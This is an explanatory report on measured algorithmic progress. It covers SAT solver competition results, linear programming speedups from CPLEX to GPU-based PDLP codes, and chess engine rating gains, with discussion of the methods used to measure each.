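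The 2016 winner, MapleCOMSPS, alternated between two phases. In one it restarted often, dropping its current choices but keeping the learned clauses. Frequent restarts help to prove that a formula has no solution. In the other phase it restarted rarely, so it could build a long assignment that might become a solution. CaDiCaL (2019) and Kissat (2020) added two more ways to find solutions. Local search starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. Target phases make the solver return to the values in the largest assignment it has found without a contradiction, so it doesn't have to rebuild that assignment.

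### The winners on one type of processor

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, on Intel Xeon processors from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per formula and 127 gigabytes of memory. The 2,000 formulas came from the 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022 competitions. Many old solvers needed repairs, for instance because they silently cut off long clauses, and the patches came to nearly 10,000 lines. The researchers dismiss the time-leap experiment partly because it ran old solvers without such repairs, and some gave wrong answers.

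The table gives exact counts for ten of the solvers, taken from two later talks by the same group, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023) and *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024). The last column covers a much larger collection of formulas from past competitions, which the organisers compiled for an anniversary contest in 2022.

| Solver | Year | 2002 set (100 formulas) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
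|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | 2 | 19 | 14 | 831 |
| Grasp | 1997 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| SatELite with MiniSat | 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 74 | 203 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
| MapleLCMDistChronoBT-DL | 2019 | 80 | 235 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 80 | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
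| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | 2022 | 80 | 249 | 281 | 3,930 |

Newer solvers solved more formulas on every set, with minor exceptions. Biere and colleagues found that most yearly gains were small, with jumps that "arguably" came every three to five years. They place one jump around 2006 and attribute it to preprocessing. Another appears in 2016 on the older sets and in 2019 on the sets from 2021 and 2022. They attribute this later jump to a combination of local search, changes in how solvers reset the values they try first, and more aggressive elimination of variables. They did not test these explanations by switching the techniques off one at a time.

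The counts cast doubt on the explanation for the earlier jump. The later talks include results for the 2005 version of MiniSat without the preprocessor, SatELite. On the 2022 set, MiniSat alone solved 135 formulas, compared with 148 for MiniSat with SatELite and 77 for BerkMin, a strong solver from 2003. On the 2021 set, MiniSat solved 141 formulas alone and 118 with SatELite. Most of the jump on these formulas therefore seems to have come from improvements to the CDCL search.

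Grasp's low counts are also surprising, since it introduced the method that all the later winners use. On the anniversary set it solved fewer formulas than Boehm1, and the large gain came only with Chaff. On some problems of the 1990s, however, the gain came immediately. Grace reproduces solving times that Marques-Silva collected. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Marques-Silva chose the examples to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware may have changed, but no plausible hardware change over two years explains a factor of 16,000. A solver from 2008 still could not solve c6288, another formula in his collection. The date and size of a burst of progress therefore depend heavily on the test problems.

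The anniversary results also show which kind of formula benefited in each period. A formula is satisfiable if it has a solution and unsatisfiable if it has none.

| Solver | Year | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat | 2008 | 1,517 | 1,510 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 1,538 | 1,932 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 1,932 | 2,021 |

From 2008 to 2014, when developers were improving inprocessing and the rules for deciding which learned clauses to keep, almost all of the gain was on unsatisfiable formulas. From 2014 to 2021, more than four fifths of the gain was on satisfiable formulas, as one would expect from local search, target phases and a separate phase for finding solutions. The total rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 443 and 483 formulas, so it can rise steadily even when progress is fast on one kind of problem and nearly stalled on another.

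The winners of 2019 and 2022 both solved 80 of the 100 formulas from 2002, the 2019 winner in a total of 29,251 seconds and the 2022 winner in 23,532. If they solved the same 80, the newer solver was 1.24 times as fast. At that rate, speed would double in about ten years. This estimate is rough because the set is small and old, and the slowest formulas account for most of the total time.

### The dispute over stagnation

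The study set out to refute the claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" for close to two decades. Biere and colleagues attribute the claim to the two inventors of Grasp. Marques-Silva made it in a 2019 talk, listed in SAT Live's *Pragmatics of SAT invited talk annonced* (2019) as "SAT: Disruption, Demise and Resurgence", and Sakallah made it at a seminar in 2023. If the claim is right, the last breakthrough came at about the time of Chaff and the first MiniSat.

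The study's conclusion is that its results disprove the view that there was no major *progress* in the last 20 years. This is a different claim, and both sides could be right. Chaff solved nearly twice as many anniversary formulas as the best solver of the 1990s. The 2005 winner solved 21 percent more than BerkMin, and since 2008 no winner has beaten the best earlier one by much more than 5 percent. Small gains still added up: the number of formulas that the best winner left unsolved fell from 2,328 in 2008 to 1,402 in 2021. (A second doubling was also impossible by 2008, when MiniSat already solved more than half of the collection.)

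The researchers have a stake in the results, as a reviewer pointed out and they acknowledge in the paper. Armin Biere wrote or co-wrote several of the winning solvers, including Lingeling and Kissat, and two of his co-authors on the paper have often helped to run the competition. They published the solvers, patches and log files, so sceptics can repeat the runs. The choice of formulas raises more serious doubts.

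Like the developers of LP codes, SAT developers tune their programs on old test problems. Kissat, which won in 2020, and its descendants, which won in 2021 and 2022, allow a rough check of how much this matters. On the 2020 set, which the developers of the two later solvers could study, the number of solved formulas rose from 248 to 271 and then 277. On the 2022 set, which was new to all three, it went from 276 to 284 and then 281. On the 2023 set, it rose from 220 to 223 and then 232. The sets differ in other ways, but tuning probably explains a good part of the gains from one year to the next.

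Tuning solvers to the test formulas does not explain the gains over longer periods. On the 2023 set, which nobody could have used to tune a solver before that year, MiniSat from 2008 solved 141 formulas, Lingeling from 2014 solved 176, and the 2022 winner solved 232.

The organisers' selection rules also put old solvers at a disadvantage. For the 2020 competition they discarded every new formula that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes, as Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) explain in *SAT Competition 2020*. They wanted problems hard enough to separate the best entrants. The 2022 winner solved about 2.5 times as many formulas as the 2008 MiniSat on the resulting set, but only 1.5 times as many on the 2022 set and 1.3 times as many on the 2011 set. The last ratio is low partly because the 2011 set has fewer hard formulas left to solve, but the measured gain clearly depends on how the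 organisers filter the problems. The 2026 competition still had a milder rule, which required each team to submit 20 new formulas, at least ten of which had to take MiniSat more than a minute.

Results from other uses of SAT solvers are mixed. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that tested the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A MaxSAT program calls a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. On all but two families of problems, the newer solvers did no better than MiniSat. One possible reason is that when each call is short, elaborate simplification takes more time than it saves. A study by Bruno Dutertre on problems about computer arithmetic found improvements over MiniSat, but the competition runner-up came only seventh in his tests. In a third study, by Biere and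 two co-authors, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin at finding variables that have the same value in every solution, a task that also takes many calls.

SAT solvers have improved, but someone whose program calls a solver thousands of times may have benefited much less than the competition results suggest.

### Smooth progress or jumps

In an earlier and broader study, Grace collected performance records for SAT, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. The main findings were that algorithms contributed an estimated 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, and that improvements tend to be incremental and form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

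Grace used the published results of the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions. The problem sets overlapped, giving 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted formula appeared in two consecutive competitions. For each case, Grace divided the fastest time any solver achieved in the later year by the fastest time in the earlier year, then averaged these ratios so that easy and hard formulas counted equally.

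| Period | Average time as a share of the earlier time | Reduction per year | Implied doubling time of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | 0.75 | 13% | 4.8 years |
| 2009 to 2011 | 0.41 | 36% | 1.6 years |
| Both periods combined | 0.65 | 19% | 3.2 years |

The true pace was probably somewhat faster, because the method gives too much weight to formulas that some solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the earlier year, and such luck tends not to repeat. Times also fell faster for hard formulas than for easy ones, by 24 percent a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds and 9 percent for those that had taken less than one second.

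These SAT figures are weak evidence that progress was smooth. They cover only two intervals, and progress was almost three times as fast in the later one. The 2011 competition used newer processors with more memory, but Grace thinks the difference is too large for hardware to explain. Solving times also changed very unevenly across formulas. Some fell to a small fraction of their earlier values, about six percent hardly changed, and a few became two to ten times longer.

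The museum data suggest a different date for the fast period. On the anniversary set, the winner of 2009 solved 436 more formulas than the winner of 2007, while the winner of 2011 solved only 210 more than the winner of 2009. Grace compared the fastest of all entrants on each formula and included handcrafted problems, while the museum counts the formulas that one winner could solve within a time limit. Progress in the same period can easily be fast by one of these measures and slow by the other.

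Whether progress seems smooth or comes in jumps depends largely on how many formulas it is measured on. A new technique usually helps with only some formulas, so a jump that looks large on one year's 400 formulas shrinks in an average over thousands from many sources. On the anniversary set, progress since 2008 looks fairly smooth, and only the arrival of Chaff stands out as a burst for SAT solving as a whole.

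### The competitions of 2023 to 2026

The counts for the four competitions since the museum's last winner come from Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*; Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024), *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*; Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*; and, for 2026, *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. All the counts are for the main track, in which each solver runs without parallel computing and has 5,000 seconds per formula.

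| Year | Winner | Formulas solved by the winner | Formulas in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SBVA-CaDiCaL | 284 | 400 |
| 2024 | Kissat-sc2024 | 306 | 400 |
| 2025 | AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 400 |
| 2026 | satsuma-iter+kissat | 276 | 300 to 600 planned |

These numbers are not comparable from year to year, because the organisers change most of the formulas every year and moved to new computers in 2025 and again in 2026. The drop in 2026 therefore does not mean that solvers became worse.

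The 2023 winner added a preprocessor to CaDiCaL that shortens formulas by introducing new variables. Suppose six clauses together require that either a, b and c are all true or d and e are both true. With a new variable x that represents the choice between the two groups, five clauses are enough. Researchers had published this idea about a decade earlier, but the 2023 solver had a better rule for choosing among equally good replacements.

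When the museum group ran this solver, the 2023 winner, on the 2023 set, it solved 285 formulas, compared with 232 for the 2022 winner. This advantage disappeared on other formulas. It solved 272 formulas from the 2022 set, compared with 281 for the 2022 winner, and was also slightly behind on the anniversary set. In their 2024 talk, Biere and colleagues suggested that several teams had submitted formulas that suited such techniques, and asked whether requiring entrants to submit their own problems had biased the results. Balyo and colleagues report that the winner's own submissions did not affect its victory, but formulas from other teams could still have biased the results.

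A new version of Kissat won the 2024 SAT Competition by 16 formulas and also came first on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, the solvers ranked behind it were descended from earlier Kissat versions, so the margin roughly measures what the Kissat team had added since those versions.

The 2025 competition gives a cleaner measure of one year's progress. *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Kissat entered was essentially the same as in 2024. This entry, Kissat-public, solved 321 formulas, and the winner, another descendant of Kissat, solved 327. Most of the rise in the winning count from 306 to 327 therefore came from different formulas and computers, and the year's improvement was closer to six formulas. The improvement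 was again uneven: the winner's average time on satisfiable formulas, with each failure counted as twice the time limit, was about half that of Kissat-public, but it solved four fewer unsatisfiable formulas.

The 2026 winner combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries. If several variables are interchangeable, swapping their values in any solution gives an equivalent solution. Satsuma adds constraints that exclude most of these equivalents, so the solver does not have to search the same possibilities repeatedly. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers now rank AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers separately, and these solvers cannot win the regular prizes.

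The parallel contests of 2026 show how hard the remaining formulas are. SAtRes reports that the main-track winner solved 276 formulas with up to 5,000 seconds on a single core. The best parallel solver, which also used Satsuma, solved 300 with 32 cores for up to 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores for up to 200 seconds. The 32-core run was allowed 6.4 times as much processor time as the single-core run and solved 24 more formulas. The 800-core run was allowed five times as much as the 32-core run and solved one more. Parallel solvers waste some of this time on coordination and duplicated work, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty. But if so much extra computation adds so few formulas, a new solver that leads by only a few may be many times more efficient.

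## Linear programming speed since the 1980s

By Robert Bixby's measurements, the commercial LP code CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster on the same machine between 1988 and 2004. Bixby wrote CPLEX, which was first released in 1988, and later co-founded a rival, Gurobi. He recounts in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that most specialists in the mid-1980s thought LP codes had matured. People had worked on the simplex method for almost forty years, and few expected it to get much faster except through better computers. CPLEX's gains led many users to regard LP as a solved problem, but progress then slowed sharply. Since about 2023, methods that run on graphics processors have again brought large gains on some problems.

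### How the three families of algorithm work

As in the workshop example, the simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges that raise the profit. Large problems can take many thousands of steps, and each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide between processors. The method's great strength is that it can reuse an old answer, because if one limit changes slightly, the old corner is usually close to the new best one. MILP codes rely on this because they solve a series of linear programs that differ only slightly from one to the next.

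Barrier methods add a penalty that keeps the plan away from the edges. For x tables and y chairs, a barrier method maximises

3x + 2y + μ·[log x + log y + log(4 − x − y) + log(5 − 2x)]

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches its limit. The method lowers μ in stages, which lets the plan move closer to the best corner.

| μ | Tables | Chairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.99 | 8.81 |
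| 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.55 | 10.30 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 1.51 | 10.48 |

A barrier method usually needs fewer than a hundred steps, even on a huge problem, but each step takes a lot of computation because it solves a system of equations involving all the constraints at once. Codes do this by factorising a matrix, which means writing it as a product of simpler matrices. The original matrix is mostly zeros, but its factors can contain far more nonzero numbers and fill the computer's memory. The work divides well between processor cores, which is why barrier methods have gained more from modern hardware than simplex has.

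First-order methods avoid factorising matrices. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which most recent first-order codes use, keeps a production plan and a price for each limited resource. In each step, it increases the planned output of any product that earns more than its resources cost at current prices, and reduces the output of any product that earns less. It then raises the price of each resource that the plan overuses and lowers the price of each resource with some left over. At the workshop's best plan, wood costs 2 per sheet and machine time costs 0.5 per hour. The resources for a table then cost 3 and those for a chair cost 2, exactly what each product earns, so the plan stops changing.

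If the workshop starts with no production and zero prices, and the step size is 0.4, the first plans are (1.2, 0.8), (2.4, 1.6) and (2.58, 2.08). The last plan needs 4.66 sheets of wood when only four are available, so the price of wood goes up and later plans shrink. The plans circle the best one as they approach it, which can take many thousands of steps. PDLP, a solver in Google's OR-Tools package, shortens the process by restarting from an average of recent plans.

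Each step of a first-order method takes little computation, because it mostly multiplies the constraint matrix by a list of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this well. A GPU can have thousands of cores that carry out the same instruction on different data (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, 2026). Simplex suits small problems and repeated solves, barrier methods suit large problems solved from scratch, and first-order methods suit problems too large to factorise. There are many exceptions, so commercial solvers often run several methods at once and keep the first answer.

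### Bixby's tests of CPLEX

Bixby (2002) examined how LP codes had improved since 1987 in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*. Koch and colleagues summarise the result as a speedup of three orders of magnitude from algorithms and three more from machines. The table compares Bixby's figures with a later one from Koch and colleagues. Yearly log growth is the natural logarithm of the speedup, divided by the number of years, so periods of different lengths can be compared.

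| Period | What the test compared | Speedup from software | Yearly log growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 | CPLEX versions | about 1,000 | 49% | 1.4 years |
| 1988–2004 | CPLEX versions, fastest of three algorithms | about 3,300 | 51% | 1.4 years |
| 1997–2001 | CPLEX versions, 677 models | 2.3 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 1997–2001 | CPLEX versions, models with over 500,000 constraints | over 20 | about 75% or more | under a year |
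| 2001–2020 | Best codes of each period | about 9 | 11% | 6.3 years |

The test sets differ, so these rates do not form one continuous series. Measured progress from 1997 to 2001 was either less than half the long-run rate or well above it, depending on the test set. Many of the 677 models were probably already easy for the 1997 version, which left little to gain. The average of 2.3 is therefore poor evidence that developers were running out of ideas in the late 1990s.

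The early figures may also exaggerate the progress of the whole field, because they start from the first release of a new code instead of the best code available in 1988. Codes for personal computers were then much slower than mainframe codes. In a 1986 comparison that Bixby describes, the best personal-computer code took 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe code. Its computer was about 15 times slower, so the software itself was about 11 times slower. If CPLEX 1.0 was similarly slow, some of its later gains only brought it up to the speed of existing mainframe codes.

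The slowdown after 2004 is better established. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had seen "essentially no improvements" since then, and he repeated the point in a 2015 talk. Part of the ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020 probably came before 2004. The 1,000-fold and 3,300-fold figures suggest a factor of about 3 between 2001 and 2004, which would leave another factor of 3 for the following sixteen years, or about 6 or 7 percent a year. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different test sets. Much of the later gain came from more processor cores, better preprocessing and faster low-level routines. Koch and colleagues found little progress in the theory.

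The way solver versions are compared can strongly affect the measured speedup on MILP problems. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 models with a limit of 30,000 seconds each. He multiplied the speedups from each version to the next and got a factor of over 29,000. Koch and colleagues also report that Andrea Lodi compared the oldest and newest of these versions directly, probably on much the same collection, and got a factor of only 67.9. The oldest version solved just 15 percent of the models in time, and a direct comparison leaves out how far past the limit it would have run on the rest. Multiplying the speedups between neighbouring versions reduces this problem, but each speedup then comes from a different set of models.

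The largest MILP speedup between consecutive CPLEX versions was more than tenfold, in 1998. Bixby attributes it to a decision to put thirty years of published ideas into CPLEX, nearly all of which commercial codes had ignored. Because researchers had done much of the work long before, dividing the speedup by the effort of CPLEX's developers in the 1990s would greatly overstate the returns.

### The 43-million-fold speedup

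The best-known speedup reported for linear programming is a factor of 43 million. It appears in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's science advisers (PCAST), which cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel. According to the report, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Sherry and Thompson quote the passage in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*.

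These figures all come from one linear programming model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives the solution times on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, in a run he started in November 2002. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The figure of 82 years appears to be the 29.8 days multiplied by a factor of 1,000 for faster hardware.

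The software gain of about 43,500-fold on this model is 13 times the average CPLEX gain of 3,300-fold over nearly the same period. The gains also continued well after 1997, with a 91-fold speedup in six years. That rate, about 75 percent a year, matches the rate for the largest models in the table above. The example therefore fairly illustrates what happened to some very large models, but it is weak evidence about typical ones.

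### Why simplex improved when barrier methods arrived

The production-planning model is also surprising because every run used the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published the first interior-point method that was both practical and provably efficient, which might have led developers to abandon simplex. AT&T's attempt to sell software based on this work largely failed. Other researchers had a strong interior-point, or barrier, code by about 1991, but simplex codes kept pace with it.

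Part of the reason was that Karmarkar's paper drew people and attention back to LP as a whole. Bixby partly credits the paper for the early development of CPLEX, which began as a simplex code. The basic simplex algorithms in commercial use had hardly changed between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, so the newcomers had plenty to improve.

One improvement was making the dual simplex method a general-purpose algorithm. The method starts from a plan that looks at least as profitable as any permitted plan but breaks some of the limits, then removes these violations step by step. Carlton Lemke had proposed it in 1954, but solvers had used it almost exclusively to re-solve slightly changed problems inside MILP searches. CPLEX added a mature version in 1994, which made its MILP solver nearly 5.5 times faster.

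Developers also found better ways to choose the next edge. A simple rule picks the variable that adds the most profit per unit, so measuring wood in square metres instead of sheets could change the choice. Steepest-edge rules compare the gain per unit of distance along each edge, which usually leads to fewer steps. John Forrest and Donald Goldfarb published variants in 1992 that made these rules practical for the dual method. Better linear algebra routines also made each step faster by skipping zeros, which make up most of the numbers in each calculation for large models.

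The new method thus gave users a second fast algorithm and raised the effort that went into the old one. The speed record alone is not enough to separate these effects. If many more people were working on LP codes in the 1990s, some of the apparent burst would be an ordinary return to more effort.

### From 139 days to 16.5 hours

For very large problems, memory can matter more than speed. In 1999 the largest linear program that fitted in the 512 megabytes of memory on Bixby's test machine had about 1.7 million variables. The problem zib03, which took CPLEX 139 days in 2009, has 29 million variables, 20 million constraints and 104 million nonzero coefficients. Simplex was unsuitable for it, and barrier methods needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had.

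Christian Bliek's 139-day run used CPLEX's barrier method and kept part of the data on disk. Each step took 56 hours, which implies about 60 steps. The later 16.5-hour run was 200 times faster, but nobody has measured how much of this speedup came from software. Much of it must have come from keeping all the data in memory and using 88 cores instead of eight threads.

In *cuPDLP-C*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023) then cut the time to 916 seconds by running an implementation of PDLP on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. This is 65 times faster than the 16.5-hour run, but the time excludes preprocessing and the answer was less precise than barrier codes normally give.

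### First-order methods on graphics processors

In 2020, no leading LP code used GPUs, and in 2023 Gurobi still described them as poorly suited to linear programming. By October 2026, Gurobi, COPT, Xpress, the open-source code HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt all offered PDLP-based methods with GPU support, according to *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026).

The speed of a first-order method depends heavily on the accuracy required. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows the plan to exceed its limits by about one ten-thousandth of their size, and allows a similar relative gap between the plan's profit and the best profit that the prices leave possible. Barrier codes usually work to 10⁻⁸. The last digits take only a few more steps in a barrier method, but a first-order method may need many times as many. Three problems from the tests by Lu and colleagues show the range. Both codes used the same preprocessing, and COPT,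 a leading commercial code, ran on an ordinary processor. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | COPT, 10⁻⁸ | cuPDLP-C, 10⁻⁴ | cuPDLP-C, 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| savsched1 | 5.56 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| rail4284 | 11.46 | 6.17 | 380 |
| cont11 | 0.19 | 386 | 3,420 |

The GPU code cuPDLP-C was slower on average than COPT on 49 standard problems, even at low accuracy. COPT took an average of 14 seconds, while cuPDLP-C took 25 seconds at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 110 seconds at 10⁻⁸.

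GPU solvers have improved quickly since then. Lu and Tang tested their new solver, H-PDLP, on the same GPU model and the same two standard collections. The averages below, in seconds, are for runs without preprocessing.

| Collection and tolerance | cuPDLP-C, early 2024 | H-PDLP, October 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 383 problems from MIPLIB, 10⁻⁴ | 10.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 383 problems from MIPLIB, 10⁻⁸ | 27.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
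| 49 problems from Mittelmann, 10⁻⁴ | 57.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 49 problems from Mittelmann, 10⁻⁸ | 173 | 39.0 | 4.4 |

These ratios correspond to yearly log growth of 54 to 61 percent, slightly more than CPLEX's in the 1990s. The ratios for the Mittelmann problems may understate progress, because the averages count each unsolved problem as if it had been solved at the time limit, and the later tests had a longer limit.

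Most of this gain came from software. *cuPDLPx*, a 2025 paper on an intermediate solver, reports speedups of 2 to 6 times over the original GPU code, from changes to both the algorithm and its implementation. The main change is that the newer codes take a step twice as long as the standard one, then average the result with the point where the current round began. The weight of that starting point shrinks from a half to a third, a quarter and so on. This damps the circling and provably speeds up convergence.

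### How GPU codes compare with the best ordinary codes

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run public comparisons of optimisation codes since the 1990s. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2025) compares ordinary codes on a desktop processor with GPU codes on an H100. It uses 65 problems, 16 of which he keeps secret so developers cannot tune their codes on them.

| Code | Hardware | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved |
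|---|---|---|---|
| COPT, GPU version | H100 | 21.2 | 64 |
| cuOpt | H100 | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT | Desktop processor | 25.3 | 65 |
| cuPDLPx | H100 | 41.1 | 61 |
| cuPDLP-C | H100 | 47.1 | 56 |
| MOSEK | Desktop processor | 83.3 | 59 |
| PDLP | Desktop processor | 421 | 50 |

The best GPU code was only about 1.2 times as fast as the best ordinary code. Even this may overstate the speed of the GPU codes, because the penalty for a failed run depends on the time limit, which was 1,000 seconds for them and 15,000 for the others. Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress are missing because their makers have withdrawn from the benchmarks, as Mittelmann explains in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

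Lu and Tang found a larger advantage. On the 49 public problems at 10⁻⁸, H-PDLP averaged 39 seconds on an H100, against 91 seconds for Gurobi's barrier method on 16 processor cores. However, they had switched off Gurobi's preprocessing and limited it to 128 gigabytes of memory. Gurobi failed on seven problems, each counted as 15,000 seconds. When both codes received the same preprocessed problems, Gurobi's average time was still about 2.3 times H-PDLP's.

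Vendors' headline figures can be best cases that are much larger than the average, as the 43-million-fold speedup was. NVIDIA advertises that cuOpt is more than 5,000 times faster than ordinary solvers, but in Mittelmann's table it was 1.13 times as fast as COPT on average.

The codes' relative speeds vary widely between problems, which the averages do not show. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that recalculates these results, found in January 2026 that the virtual best solver was about three times as fast as the fastest single code and 4.7 times as fast as COPT on an ordinary processor. In a separate benchmark, which requires an exact corner and includes only ordinary codes, the virtual best solver was only 1.15 times as fast as COPT. GPU codes therefore probably add a great deal on the problems that suit them. Repeating the comparison of virtual best solvers that gave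 the ninefold gain for 2001 to 2020 would show a much larger recent gain than the averages for single codes suggest.

GPU codes have their clearest advantage on problems that are too large to factorise. Lu and colleagues tried five problems derived from facility-layout questions, each with 6 million variables. COPT solved none within an hour by either simplex or barrier, while cuPDLP-C solved each in 64 to 437 seconds to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables on eight GPUs.

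Reliability is still a weakness at this scale. In March 2026 an update to Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) reported results for twelve huge problems on a newer GPU, the B200. Between them, the four codes solved eleven of the problems, but no single code solved more than eight. The other runs crashed, ran out of memory or ran out of time.

### Whether the GPU gains are a burst

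The efficiency factor compares programs on the same computer, which is difficult when the new programs need a new kind of processor. On an ordinary processor, PDLP took about 17 times as long as COPT in Mittelmann's tests, so the first-order method alone brought no gain on typical problems. Moving to an H100 cut the average time to about a ninth, although the shorter time limit for GPU codes exaggerates the improvement. Better software then made GPU codes about five times faster on the same hardware. The method and the processor each depended on the other, much as CDCL made faster computers more useful for SAT solving.

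Barrier methods are now moving to GPUs too. Montoison, Pacaud and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers*, attribute this to new software that factorises sparse matrices efficiently on GPUs. In NVIDIA's own tests, cuOpt's GPU barrier method was on average more than twice as fast as a popular commercial code on large problems. Some of the recent gain therefore comes from GPUs rather than from first-order methods.

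Progress has come in a burst on huge problems where a moderately accurate answer is enough. The time to solve zib03 fell 65-fold in about three years, and some previously unsolvable problems became solvable in minutes. On typical benchmark problems, the best GPU codes are 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as the best ordinary ones. This is a modest gain, equal to roughly two to eight years of progress at the 2001 to 2020 rate of 11 percent a year.

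GPU codes sped up rapidly from 2024 to 2026, but the best available speed improved less. These codes started well behind COPT, so much of their improvement was catching up. The same may have been true of CPLEX in its early years.

Many linear programs have gained even less so far because they arise inside MILP solvers, which need a solution at an exact corner of the feasible region to reuse in the next solve. Barrier and first-order methods stop near the optimal solution but not at a corner. Crossover, the extra stage that finds a corner, works like simplex and is hard to run in parallel. In Mittelmann's 2025 tests, crossover added 52 percent to COPT's average time on a CPU and 246 percent to MOSEK's. Even if a GPU cut the time for COPT's main calculation to zero, the full solve would still take about a third as long as before.

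## Chess engine strength and neural evaluation

On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that scores positions and runs on the same kind of processor the engine already used. Its effect is therefore easier to separate from that of hardware than in linear programming, where a new method and a new kind of processor arrived together. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network beat the engine's older scoring rules by 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games. Over the previous three years the engine had gained fewer than 50 points a year.

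### How engines became faster and better

A chess engine stores a position, generates the legal moves, scores positions and decides which lines to search further. Programmers have improved all four of these tasks. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the main advances.

Modern engines store a position as a set of 64-bit numbers, each with one bit per square. One number might mark the squares that hold white pawns. A 64-bit processor can then update a rook's possible moves along a row in two steps, whereas older programs checked the squares one by one.

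Most engines before 2020 scored positions with handwritten formulas. A pawn counted for 100 points, a knight or bishop for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000. Further terms rewarded advanced pawns, mobile pieces and a sheltered king. Programmers had to keep the formulas fairly simple, because an engine that scores slowly searches fewer positions in the same time.

With alpha-beta pruning and the best possible move ordering, each extra level of search multiplies the work by only about 6. To get close to this, engines search one level deep, then two, then three, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. They also save the scores of positions in a table, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

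None of these methods changes the result of a search to a given depth, but further savings require some risk. With late move reductions, an engine searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, so it sometimes misses a good move. Regan lists this technique among those that programmers credit with much of the gain from software.

### The long rating records

The longest record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other and publishes their ratings. The best program in 1984 was rated 1,631. By July 2020 the best rating was 3,558, according to Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. That is an average gain of 54 points a year for 36 years.

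These gains come partly from faster hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes that the leading engine ran on a 4 MHz processor in 1984, a 1,200 MHz processor in 2005 and a 3,600 MHz processor in 2020. The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate, as the 2008 jump shows. AI Impacts quotes Grace's finding that SSDF introduced a new computer at the same time as a new engine, Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained 120 points.

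Rybka 3 was still a large improvement in software. CCRL, a volunteer group that also rates engines, did not change its hardware at that time. In its ratings, reproduced in the discussion of Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Rybka 3 was 101 points above the previous version.

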